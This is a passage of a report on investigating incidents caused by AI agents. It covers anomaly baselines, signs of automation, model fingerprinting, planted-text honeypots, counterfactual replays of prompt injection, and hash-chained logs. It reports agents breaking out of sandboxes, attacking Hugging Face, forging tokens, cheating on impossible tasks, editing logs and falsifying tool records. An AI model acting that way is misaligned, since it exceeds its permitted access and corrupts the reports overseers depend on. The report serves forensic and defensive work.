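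The features must also be specific enough to distinguish serious violations from minor ones. In one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A baseline that counted only messages would have missed the change.

Conditioning the baseline on the task can make real misconduct look normal. A scan during a hacking test gets a low anomaly score, much as OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the run in June after tracing the port sweep to ExploitGym. The baseline should therefore include the target of an action, so that a scan of the company's own network is flagged even during a test where scanning the assigned practice machine is normal.

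Elastic similarly suggests adjusting alerts for noisy but routine activity, such as repeated software installation, based on the machine's role and the program that started the activity. It would keep alerts for a few consequential events, including collecting credentials and connecting to unusual destinations, even when an approved agent is responsible. These events should be rare in most tasks, even if the commands leading up to them are strange.

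### Language models as a filter for alerts

Hugging Face detected the July break-in through triage by a language model, which sorted alerts by importance. This shows that software can find a real intrusion by agents among many weak signals. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' actions failed and that those failures made the successful ones harder to see. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing how it had to connect thousands of minor events across several systems.

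A language model is well suited to this because it can read alerts from different tools and judge whether they are related. Five failed requests, a new login and an unfamiliar process might each warrant a low anomaly score, but the sequence suggests a break-in.

The success came late. Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about 46 hours later. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the alerts were not given high enough priority and nobody combined them in time. This is compatible with Hugging Face's own account if the triage eventually connected the signals.

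Part of the delay may have been in reaching people, which better scoring would not have fixed. Hugging Face later changed its paging, which implies that serious alerts had not always reached a responder quickly.

Language models also helped Hugging Face investigate after the discovery. Hugging Face first sent its evidence to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, including separating real damage from decoy activity. Other companies could prepare for the same problem by testing a model they control before they need it.

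One detected intrusion does not show how many false alarms the triage produces or how many attacks it misses. Elastic later replayed the incident through its own language-model tool, but the replay used invented data based on public reports, so it demonstrates the product without measuring its error rate.

### Unusual activity and its cause

Dana's 3 a.m. session scores 15 bits whether Dana was stealing data, an intruder had Dana's password, a coding agent was using the account, or Dana had just joined a project with a deadline. The score measures how rare the activity is when the account is being used normally. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how likely the activity is under each one, which a baseline of normal behavior does not show.

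Researchers often design detectors that don't distinguish rogue employees from outsiders using an employee's credentials. Kantchelian and colleagues include both among the threats that Facade should catch. Kausar and colleagues go further and define an insider to include a stolen account that looks legitimate in the logs. This makes sense for raising an alert, since both cases need attention, but a correct alert from such a detector does not show that an employee did anything wrong.

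The absence of an alert does not clear anyone. An insider who copies only files they use every day may never get a high anomaly score, while an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network probably will. A well-made baseline can therefore be much better at finding outsiders than insiders.

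## Signs that software rather than a person is acting

The commands in an unusual session may come from a person, a script, or an AI agent. A script follows steps that someone wrote in advance, while an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. An agent's session should show both work that is too fast or too continuous for a person, which points to software, and sensible responses to surprises, which point to something more flexible than a script.

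### Speed, parallel work and working hours

The simplest measure is the time between a result and the next command. Reworr and Volkov (2024) found in *LLM Agent Honeypot* that the hacking agents they tested typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A person needs several seconds to read and type. But most of the bots they recorded on the internet were just as quick, so a fast reply rules out a person but could come from either an agent or a script.

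A slow reply does little to rule out software. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig attributes to an agent. The attacker's steps in fixing a failed login came 11 to 19 seconds apart, so the 1.7-second test would class them as human.

A better measure is how much new work is done in each interval. In that attack, a 15-line program that corrected the fault arrived 31 seconds after the login failed. If each line had 40 characters, a fast typist at eight characters a second would need 75 seconds just to type it. A person could not have typed the program in time, but could have pasted it from a chatbot.

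Investigators can also count the sessions that receive different instructions at the same time. In *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), an intruder ran eight sessions on one server within 113 seconds, from six network addresses. Clark considers this beyond a human operator. However, the addresses belonged to a relay service that can spread one sender's traffic over many addresses, so they don't show that several operators were at work. Clark also calls the pace "sub-second", but the commands Clark quotes with times were 8 to 22 seconds apart, slow enough for a person to paste them.

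An actor's working hours can help distinguish software from a person when the activity lasts several days. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which averaged one every 22 seconds for nearly 108 hours, including nights. One person could not keep that up, but a script or a team working in shifts could. An average can hide long breaks, so investigators should check the longest pause. Constant activity is almost no evidence in a training system that never stops.

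A pause can be a sign that a person was involved. In the intrusion with eight sessions, 48 minutes passed between the end of the first stage and the first use of a stolen cloud credential. Clark suggests the attacker was moving credentials from one set of tools to another, which a person might have done by hand. Clark attributes only the later stage to an agent.

### Reactions to errors, comments and invented names

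A script can handle only the failures that its author foresaw. To test for adaptation, investigators check whether the command after each error responds to that particular error. In the extortion attack, a storage server returned data in a format other than the one requested, and the attacker's next program read the new format. Clark counted more than 600 distinct programs in the operation. Such corrections make a simple script unlikely, although a careful programmer can anticipate common errors. People adapt too, so adaptation is most convincing when it is also very fast.

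Comments in the code are another clue, because people rarely explain code they will run once and throw away, but language models often do so by default. The extortion programs contained comments that ranked databases by their expected payoff. Such comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but a person may still have decided to run it. Comments can also be wrong. According to one, the attacker had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that.

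The format of commands can suggest that software will read the output. The intruder in the eight-session case put separators between results and cut long output to 30 or 40 lines, which would help a model that can read only a limited amount of text at a time. Clark acknowledges that any one of these habits could appear in a well-made human script. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes another case, in which the attacker first sent harmless messages such as "hello" to test its delivery method, as careful programmers also do.

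Models also guess plausible names when they lack the real ones. Investigators can look for requests for files, tables or accounts that do not exist and that nothing in the session had mentioned. An insider who knows the system would be less likely to make such requests, but ordinary scanning tools also make them when they try long lists of common names.

An investigator can mistake a real name for one that a model invented. The intruder with eight sessions asked for database tables typical of a particular AI application, plus one called "credential" that the application does not have. That name may have come from a list of the database's tables, which the intruder had requested eight seconds earlier, though Clark treats it as a model's guess.

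The ransom note in the extortion attack was similarly ambiguous. It gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet with 737 transactions, and Clark could not determine whether the model had made a mistake or the attacker controlled the wallet.

### Planted text and the Palisade honeypot

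A more active test is to plant instructions that a language model might follow. Reworr and Volkov did this with a honeypot, a decoy system for attracting and studying attackers. They put deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and placed messages to language models in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. One message asked the reader to enter a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would not respond correctly, and a person would probably need more than two seconds to do so.

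By January 2025, after about three months, the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents. A visitor counted as a potential agent if it responded to the planted text, and as a confirmed one if it also replied quickly. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

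The true number of agents could therefore be lower than eight. It could also be higher, because the honeypot missed any agent that ignored the messages. The servers offered only one kind of remote login, so the result provides little information about attacks on other services or better-protected targets.

Sysdig has used similar bait. In the case with the "hello" messages, the attacker's software requested a web address in a planted error message. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over the address. But a simple program that follows every address it finds would also have requested it, so a question that requires understanding, like the one about the president, is a better test.

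Newer agents are more suspicious of planted text. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models with a message asking the attacking agent to name its model. None of the 30 attacks produced the true name. Agents often replied with something else, such as a placeholder, which could still reveal that they were language models. But in all 21 runs checked for suspicion, the agent recognized the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of them it also called the server a honeypot or trap. Planted text can therefore both expose an agent and warn its operator.

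### What Hugging Face could infer by July 16

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that the agent system behind the break-in at the company appeared to be built on a harness for security research. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and runs its commands. The company cited the scale of the activity and a control channel that kept moving between public services. It did not explain how it had ruled out an elaborate script.

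Signs reported by the responders and summarized by Elastic help explain the inference. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, as several agents might if they did not share their results. It also made skilled moves and then sent malformed or pointless commands. A person with that skill would be unlikely to send so many bad commands, and a script's author would normally have removed the broken ones. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face on another difference, "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

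The intruder's searches also contained terms from a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the recovered logs included submissions to an evaluation. In hindsight, these are the strongest signs that the attack came from somebody's test. It isn't clear when the company understood them. The July 16 disclosure does not mention a test, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on July 27, after OpenAI had accepted responsibility.

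None of this identified the model, because the model ran elsewhere. Hugging Face could see commands and their effects, and later some of the agents' logs, but not the account used to run the model.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. As the model's provider, Anthropic could examine the group's accounts and requests, so it did not have to infer the model's involvement from traces on a victim's computers. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, sometimes making several requests a second, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

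### Why automation does not reveal whose agent it is

Signs that software is acting do not show whether the agent is the company's own or an outsider's. An agent in training and one working for a criminal can both reply quickly, recover from errors and write comments in throwaway code. They may also use the same model. Hugging Face was right about the automation, but the same evidence would have fit a criminal's agents.

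Signs of automation would be even less informative in the 3 a.m. case, because agents are supposed to be working on a training server. The same signs would be much more alarming on a payroll server where no agent should be running, but they still would not show who was responsible.

These signs are harder to interpret when employees work through agents. If Dana uses a coding agent all day, fast and adaptive commands are normal for Dana's account and could come from Dana's agent or an intruder's. Elastic recommends treating connections to common AI services as background information when investigating a computer, not as a sign of attack by themselves. If an account normally runs commands through an agent, slow typing with mistakes might be more suspicious than machine speed.

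Investigators can learn more by checking whether the commands appear in the transcript of an agent the company runs. An outsider's agent would usually store its transcript elsewhere. But if no transcript matches, the company may have failed to keep one, or an employee may have used an unapproved agent.

### Recognizing a particular model

Automation alone does not show whose agent is acting, so investigators may try to identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that, in what looked like ordinary steps in the agent's work, required an attacking agent to state its model's name or write some text, such as a record of a planned change, before it could obtain credentials. They tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack.

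Their software identified writing style from sequences of two to five characters. It gave more weight to sequences that were rare across the texts, then compared the result with the average for each known model. Using style alone, it named the right model in 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing among 15 models. Accuracy varied with the decoy and with whether the software had seen the same kind of task and harness before. Combining style with the names that agents gave raised accuracy to between 90 and 92 percent.

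When identifying themselves, agents often gave the name of a retired model, and 13 of the 15 models at some point gave the name of the same old version of Anthropic's Claude. An investigator who found that name in a log and blamed Claude would often be wrong. The researchers therefore ignored common false names and used the first plausible name that remained.

They also told six models to lie about their names:

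| Method | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy when told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The name given | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Name if plausible, otherwise style | 100% | 8% |
| Name only if the model is in the reference collection, otherwise style | 100% | 79% |

Style was much more reliable than names, but this test was small and used only one kind of attack. The last method worked well because the false names belonged to models outside the reference collection. An attacker who chose a name from inside the collection could still defeat it.

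The harness also leaves traces. Harnesses differ in whether they hide passwords from the model, when they cut off a slow command, and whether they run several commands at once. Pasquini and colleagues used a decoy to measure these differences and identified the correct harness, out of four, in 92 percent of runs. A developer's private harness might be a better clue to the operator than a widely available model.

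Few real victims will have such decoys in place. Pasquini and colleagues cite another method that identified a model's family from its shell commands in 98 percent of sessions, but its developers tested it on only seven models in a single scenario. Other methods require conditions that an investigator may not have:

- Zhao, Wu and Zhang's *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies a model from how it repairs failed tool calls, but the investigator has to give the agent its instructions.
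- Kang, Jeong and colleagues' *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses network and browser traces to recognize web agents. It distinguishes agent products, several of which can run on the same model.
- Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues' *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browser agent, but assumes that someone has already established that the visitor is an agent. It also tests the harder case in which the model is unfamiliar and the right answer is "unknown".

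Unfamiliar models are a serious problem for this kind of attribution, because a classifier that must choose from a list will pick the closest model even if the true one is missing. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so a collection built from public models would not have contained it. OpenAI could have added that model to its own collection using a few recorded runs.

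Suppose a developer thinks its own agent and an outsider's are equally likely to have caused an incident. Its classifier recognizes the developer's model in 90 percent of that model's sessions and wrongly reports it in 1 percent of other models' sessions. If only the developer can use the model, a match raises the probability that its own agent was responsible to 99 percent. If 30 percent of outside attackers use the same model, a match raises it to only 76 percent. Even a correct match would not show whether the agent had strayed from its task or was following instructions that an attacker had planted.

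## When someone else steers the agent

Suppose investigators find the command that made the 3 a.m. connection in the transcript of episode 48213. They know that one of the company's own agents ran it, but a person or another agent may have led the agent to do so.

An outsider can steer an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its task and everything it reads as one long text, and sometimes treats a sentence from a web page as an instruction. An outsider can also plant code in a software package that the agent installs.

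An insider can tell an agent to do something they would not do themselves. Dana might ask a coding agent to collect unreleased results and copy them to an outside server. A delegation token would name both Dana and the agent, but investigators would need the stored request to learn what Dana asked for. An attacker who controls Dana's computer could make the same request in Dana's name.

Agents can also lead each other astray, through messages or credentials they leave behind, without anyone intending it.

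### Removing one thing at a time

In all these cases, something caused an action if the action would not have happened without it, everything else being equal. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The main possible causes of an agent's action are the planted text, a person's instruction and the model's own tendency to act that way. Investigators can remove each in turn and see whether the action still happens.

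Reading the transcript is a poor substitute. An agent might read a hostile web page at 2:58 and open a forbidden connection at 3:00 that it would have opened anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite an example from research on finding the decisive mistake in a failed run. Always blaming the last step is correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing tests, but it does little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step researchers can confirm by rerunning them.

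Investigators should therefore rerun the episode. Because models choose their words partly at random, one rerun proves little, so the test compares how often the action happens over many runs:

1. Restore the sandbox to its state just before the agent first read the suspect text. Cut it off from real networks and provide harmless stand-ins for the services it used.
2. Prepare two versions of the episode. One keeps the suspect text, and the other has harmless text of similar length in its place, so that the agent has just as much to read.
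3. Run each version many times with the same model version, task, tools and settings.
4. Count the runs in which the agent takes the action. Define the action beforehand, and give the counting to someone who doesn't know which version each run used.

The starting point matters because an agent may already have acted on the text, for example by downloading a script that would remain after investigators removed the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the event when the aim is to measure its whole effect.

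The same method works for a person's instruction. If Dana asked the agent to "get the data out of there, whatever it takes", investigators can rerun the task with a routine request in place of that sentence. They can also rerun it with the original wording to judge whether Dana expected what the agent did. If the agent breaks into another system in one of 50 runs, Dana probably didn't expect it. If it does so in 45 of 50, and Dana had used the agent for months, it is harder to believe that Dana was surprised.

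Nobody can delete a model's tendency, but investigators can rerun the episode with a different model or an earlier version of the same one.

### An example with 100 runs

Suppose the agent in episode 48213 was updating a software library and read a web page containing a planted instruction to upload some files to an outside address. Investigators run the episode 50 times with the planted instruction and 50 times with harmless text in its place. The agent uploads the files in 18 runs with the instruction (36 percent) and in one run without it (2 percent).

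Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the planted text made no difference, the 19 uploads should split fairly evenly between the two groups, and the probability of at least 18 falling in the group with the text would be about 7 in a million. The size of the effect is less certain. The measured difference is 34 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 48.

Investigators can also estimate how likely it is that the original upload depended on the text. If the text never prevents an upload, the share of uploads with the text that would not have happened without it is:

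(0.36 − 0.02) / 0.36 ≈ 94%

One upload in 50 runs is also compatible with a true rate of 10 percent, which would lower this share to 72 percent. More runs without the text would narrow the range.

The result doesn't identify who wrote the text, because the text would have the same effect in a replay whether an outsider, an insider or another agent put it there. Investigators would have to check who edited the page and when.

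The result also doesn't rule out a problem with the model, because a 2 percent rate without the text is high for an agent that runs thousands of times. If the agent attempts this task 10,000 times in training and the planted page appears in 100 of those episodes, the measured rates imply 36 uploads with the page and 198 without it. The page probably caused the upload under investigation, but most uploads would have another cause.

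If there were instead 18 uploads in one group and 17 in the other, the text would be unlikely to be the cause, and investigators should look at the task and the model. If neither group had any uploads, the replay would have failed to reproduce the incident. That would not show that the original upload was impossible, because an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of not occurring in 50.

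### When a replay differs from the original

A restored sandbox can differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each snapshot into five copies. A fixed program, not a language model, then continued the run from each copy. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed with each other. But when the simulated tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, the copies departed from the original run at nine of the 24 points, and with a 20 percent failure rate they departed from it at 20 of the 24.

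The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so an investigator who compared only the outcomes would have noticed nothing wrong.

A comparison of rates doesn't require each rerun to match the original exactly. But if all 50 reruns start at the same point in the random sequence, they may all encounter the same tool failures and so test the agent under only one set of conditions. It is better to vary the sequence, and to check that reruns with nothing removed behave much like the original episode.

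Small changes to an agent's run also grow quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the option a web-navigating agent had first chosen and let it continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time and were often on quite different pages. Investigators therefore can't compare two runs and treat every later difference as an effect of the planted text.

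Some episodes are too unstable for a replay to be informative. Canale and Soulis tested whether replacing one action would rescue a failed run. They compared each result with a "paired placebo", in which the agent repeats its original action after the same restart, so that they wouldn't credit a proposed fix with a recovery that would have happened anyway. They discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because restarting alone changed the outcome too often. Their environment was a simulated back office that they could restore exactly. Episodes that used live websites would probably be less stable.

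The model may be unavailable, like the research model whose weights OpenAI locked down after the July incident. A developer could contain a dangerous model and still keep one copy on an isolated system for supervised replays. Without the exact version, investigators can test a related model, but the change of model might cause any difference in behavior they see.

### When the attacker and the model were both needed

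Planted instructions don't always work. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), a study of prompt injection, sorts runs into those in which the agent carried out the hostile instruction and those in which it ignored the instruction and finished its task. In the example above, the agent ignored the text in 32 of 50 runs. Investigators can learn more by repeating the test with an earlier version of the model:

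| Model | Uploads with the planted text | Uploads without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version in the incident | 18 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Earlier version | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Removing the planted text or replacing the model nearly eliminates the uploads. By the earlier formula, 94 percent of the uploads depended on the text and 94 percent depended on the model. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because most of the uploads needed both causes, so it makes no sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

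The company has to respond to both the attacker and the model's vulnerability. The next hostile page may work just as well if the company only removes this one, and whoever planted the text can still try something else if it only retrains the model. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not treat adversary-instructed actions as the primary cause of a control incident. That is reasonable for sorting incidents, but a developer that stopped there could overlook a change in training that made its model easier to hijack.

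A successful fix is also weak evidence about the cause. Blocking all outside traffic would have stopped all 18 uploads, but the open network doesn't explain why the agent tried to upload the files. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about their benchmark, which rewards any action that rescues a run, whether or not it corrects the earliest mistake.

When investigators suspect both a person's request and a planted text, they can test the two in combination. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defense that does this while an agent is working. It reruns a step in four versions, with the user's request kept or masked and the untrusted content kept or cleaned, and prevents the reruns from having real effects. If the agent still proposes the harmful action with the request masked, but not once the content is cleaned, the content is probably causing it. If the agent proposes the action only when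 the request is present, and still does so after the content is cleaned, suspicion shifts to the person or to someone using that person's account.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Constantin (2026) summarizes the company's account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.

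On October 20, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

On its own, the activity on October 20 might well have looked like an employee's account using an approved company tool. That could suggest a disloyal engineer or an AI tool that had exceeded its instructions. The evidence for an outsider comes from the earlier malware and fake recruiter.

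Whether the AI tool caused the theft depends on how the question is put. If Binance kept the requests and a working copy of the tool, a replay could help show whether the attackers would have reached the two developers' systems that day without the tool. It could not show whether the theft would have happened anyway, because that depends on what the attackers would have tried next. They had prepared for five months, so they would probably have looked for another route. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps were conventional and that none required a model.

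How much the model contributed depends on what the attackers requested. If they asked for something engineers routinely ask for, almost any model would have complied, and the main weakness was the tool's or the account's access. If they had to persuade the tool to ignore a rule, its readiness to do so was also a cause. Running the same requests through another model would help distinguish these cases.

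Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. But investigators elsewhere should be careful about treating a late or incomplete report as a sign that the employee was working with the attackers.

### Agents that lead other agents astray

An agent can affect later agents through what it leaves behind. On July 19, agents at OpenAI forged an administrator token using a key left by earlier agents. They also found token-forging code that the earlier agents had left. OpenAI reports that the agents that forged the token ran on a different internal model from the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

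Investigators often link two attacks to one actor because the attacks used the same tools, so an investigator who recognized the old key and code could easily have blamed the earlier model. In this case, the only link between the two sets of agents was the server they shared, and shutting down the first model alone would not have stopped the second.

Nobody needed to instruct the second set of agents. Unlike a planted instruction, which can give an agent a new goal, a leftover key gives it the means to pursue a goal it already has. Replaying the run without the key might stop the forgery, but that wouldn't show that the key had corrupted the agents. A better test would replace the key with one that looks real but doesn't work, and count attempts as well as successes. If the agents still tried to use it, their willingness was part of the cause.

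An agent can also affect other agents through the software they run. OpenAI reports that, from July 9, agents replaced a trusted software image on the package server with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the replacement. If one had, code chosen by these agents would have run in another agent's sandbox, under that sandbox's identity.

The message board influenced agents more directly. Agents there asked each other for help and handed out work, and Greenblatt and the METR staff think some may have taken these messages as instructions. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents pressed others with little budget left to try experiments that could ruin the recruited agents' own tasks. One researcher noted that the agents had collaborated with other agents during training,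 which might explain why they cooperated so readily.

The board was only part of the cause. The task developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. Without it, many would probably have kept trying to cheat, but far fewer would have attacked Hugging Face. Investigators with access to the model could check this by restarting agents from just before they found the board, with its messages removed.

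Removing messages one at a time would be misleading. If 20 agents had posted the same working method, deleting any one post would change nothing, and investigators would wrongly clear all 20. They should therefore also remove messages in groups, such as everything from one coordinator or everything about one target. They should test saved notes in a similar way. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a system for identifying harmful records when agents reuse records of past work. It replays tasks from the same starting point with the original record and with a neutralized one.

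Investigators can also present the same message as coming from a user, a tool or another agent, to test whether the agent followed it because of its content or its apparent source. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false statement when it appeared to come from outside their own reasoning.

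## Which records an investigator can trust

Investigators replay an episode from its transcript, so if the transcript of episode 48213 is false, they will be testing commands that never ran. They also need accurate records to trace an action to an account or compare its timing with an episode. For each record, they therefore need to ask which of the suspects could have changed it.

### Ranking records by who could have altered them

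An agent can usually rewrite any file in its own sandbox, but it shouldn't be able to reach the firewall's log on another machine. If the suspect in the 3 a.m. case is an agent, the main records rank roughly as follows, from least to most trustworthy:

| Record | Who could alter it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Files and logs inside the sandbox | The agent, any program it ran, an intruder in the sandbox | Leads, such as the text of a script |
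| The agent's transcript | Staff who run the training software, an agent that can interfere with its tools | What the model read and wrote |
| Logs on the host machine | Anyone with administrator rights there, including an escaped agent | Which programs ran in which sandbox |
| Cloud and network logs on separate systems | Administrators of those systems, anyone with their credentials | Where traffic went and which identity asked for it |
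| Records at other companies | Those companies' staff, an intruder who has broken in there too | Whether the action reached its target |

A transcript is good evidence that the model wrote a command, but weaker evidence of what the command did. The model runs on machines outside the sandbox, so the training software can record its text directly. The results of its commands come from the sandbox, where the agent may have interfered with them.

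Some of OpenAI's agents edited log files in their sandboxes to try to remove signs of cheating. Greenblatt and the METR staff found that the transcripts came from a different source, so the edits did not affect them.

A record can become less trustworthy during an incident. OpenAI reports that on July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. From then on, a log stored on that machine was no more reliable than a file in the sandbox. Investigators should work out when a suspect gained control of each machine and look for copies of its logs that had reached another system before then.

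Such copies don't always exist. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held it. Greenblatt and the METR staff saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. They think it unlikely that tampering changed the board much, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

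Which records an investigator can trust most also depends on the suspect. An employee who runs the logging system may be able to alter records that no agent can reach. In that case, another company's records may be the only ones the employee can't control.

Two records that agree are much more convincing if different people control them. If the transcript and the firewall log both show an upload to the same address, anyone faking the upload would have had to falsify both. A dashboard that copies its data from the firewall log adds no further evidence, because it would repeat any error in the log.

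### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An append-only log accepts new entries but provides no way to change or delete old ones. Someone who controls the underlying storage may still be able to alter it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of limited size, called a hash. In a chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

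*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Suppose a firewall logs three connections. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number of kilobytes sent, and keeps the last three digits. If the chain starts from 500 and the first connection sent 120 kilobytes, the calculation gives 31 × 500 + 120 = 15,620, so the first hash is 620. An intruder later changes the second entry from 4,096 kilobytes to 40.

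| Entry | Kilobytes sent | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2:58 a.m.) | 120 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 (3:00 a.m.) | 4,096, changed to 40 | 316 | 260 |
| 3 (3:02 a.m.) | 75 | 871 | 135 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates its hash will get 260, while the log still contains 316. If the intruder replaces that hash too, the third hash no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes and make the log consistent again. Investigators can then detect the edit only if someone has kept a copy of the original final hash, 871, where the intruder can't reach it. If the firewall sends its latest hash to a separate system every minute, the intruder can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the firewall last sent one.

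With the toy function, it is easy to alter an entry without changing its hash. For example, changing 4,096 to 1,096 leaves the hash at 316. SHA-256, a common real hash function, produces numbers of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. If the firewall had wrongly recorded 40 kilobytes, the chain would preserve the error. If the firewall never wrote an entry, the chain can't recover it and would have no break to suggest that it was missing. When a hash doesn't match, investigators know that someone changed the log, but they need a backup to find out what it originally contained.

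Hashes also help investigators check software after a break-in. According to noze, Hugging Face compared its published software packages and images with their expected hashes and found that they matched. The match is good evidence that nobody had altered them, provided the intruder could not also change the expected hashes.

*the agents used better integrity primitives than their*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers should protect transcripts by having a program outside the agent's control sign and timestamp each record of a tool call and link the records in a hash chain. The post points out that OpenAI's agents had begun signing some of their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages.

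Signing would make it much harder to rewrite a transcript later, but an agent could still falsify a result before the signing program received it. To detect that, investigators would need a separate record of what ran, made by a machine the agent did not control.

### The dispute over OpenAI's transcripts

In the OpenAI case, Greenblatt and the METR staff found that agents had falsified tool records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. Greenblatt describes the cases they saw as easy-to-notice tests. But their search missed at least one known case, and subtler falsification might leave no trace in a transcript.

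OpenAI's technical report also describes agents' attempts to tamper with their outputs and logs. According to the report, none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-call records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors ultimately see. The LessWrong post says this claim "has been proved false".

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that nobody altered its logs after its software wrote them. Greenblatt and the METR staff found no successful edits of that kind either. The logs would then accurately record what the sandboxes returned, even though some of it was false. The accounts are also compatible if graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI does not describe the logs well enough to tell whether either explanation is correct.

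If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors always received true results, its statement is hard to reconcile with the finding, unless those systems had a separate source. But the finding doesn't prove the statement false, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what its monitors received for the tool calls in the 96 transcripts where the investigators found falsified records.

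The dispute matters most when a transcript is the only evidence that clears an agent. The investigators could see agents preparing to falsify results. Once such preparations appear in a transcript, an investigator should check its later results against another source before relying on them.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face had records from its own servers but no transcripts from OpenAI. Its staff filled part of the gap with the agents' logs, which they recovered from the rented sandbox. The agents had full control of that sandbox, so those logs were not very trustworthy by themselves. Hugging Face's own logs were harder for the agents to alter, at least until the agents gained control of some of its servers, but they covered only activity that reached its systems.

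According to the summary Schneier quotes, the company's staff extracted commands and test submissions from the recovered logs and looked for corresponding events in the company's own logs, especially those from its dataset-processing machines and API. They sorted the roughly 17,600 actions they recovered into about 6,280 groups.

An action that appears only in the agents' logs is less certain than one that also appears in Hugging Face's records. The action may have failed before reaching Hugging Face, it may have been aimed at another company, or Hugging Face's record of it may be missing.

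The agents had also encrypted much of their data. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help decode most of it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only 25 percent of the stolen secrets, and the company found the rest after working out the encoding. Missing them could have left many stolen passwords and keys in use.

According to noze, network records showed no transfer large enough for agents to have copied one of the company's internal databases in bulk. The list of recovered commands could not have ruled this out, because the company failed to recover some commands. A record of traffic volume would show a large transfer whatever command caused it.

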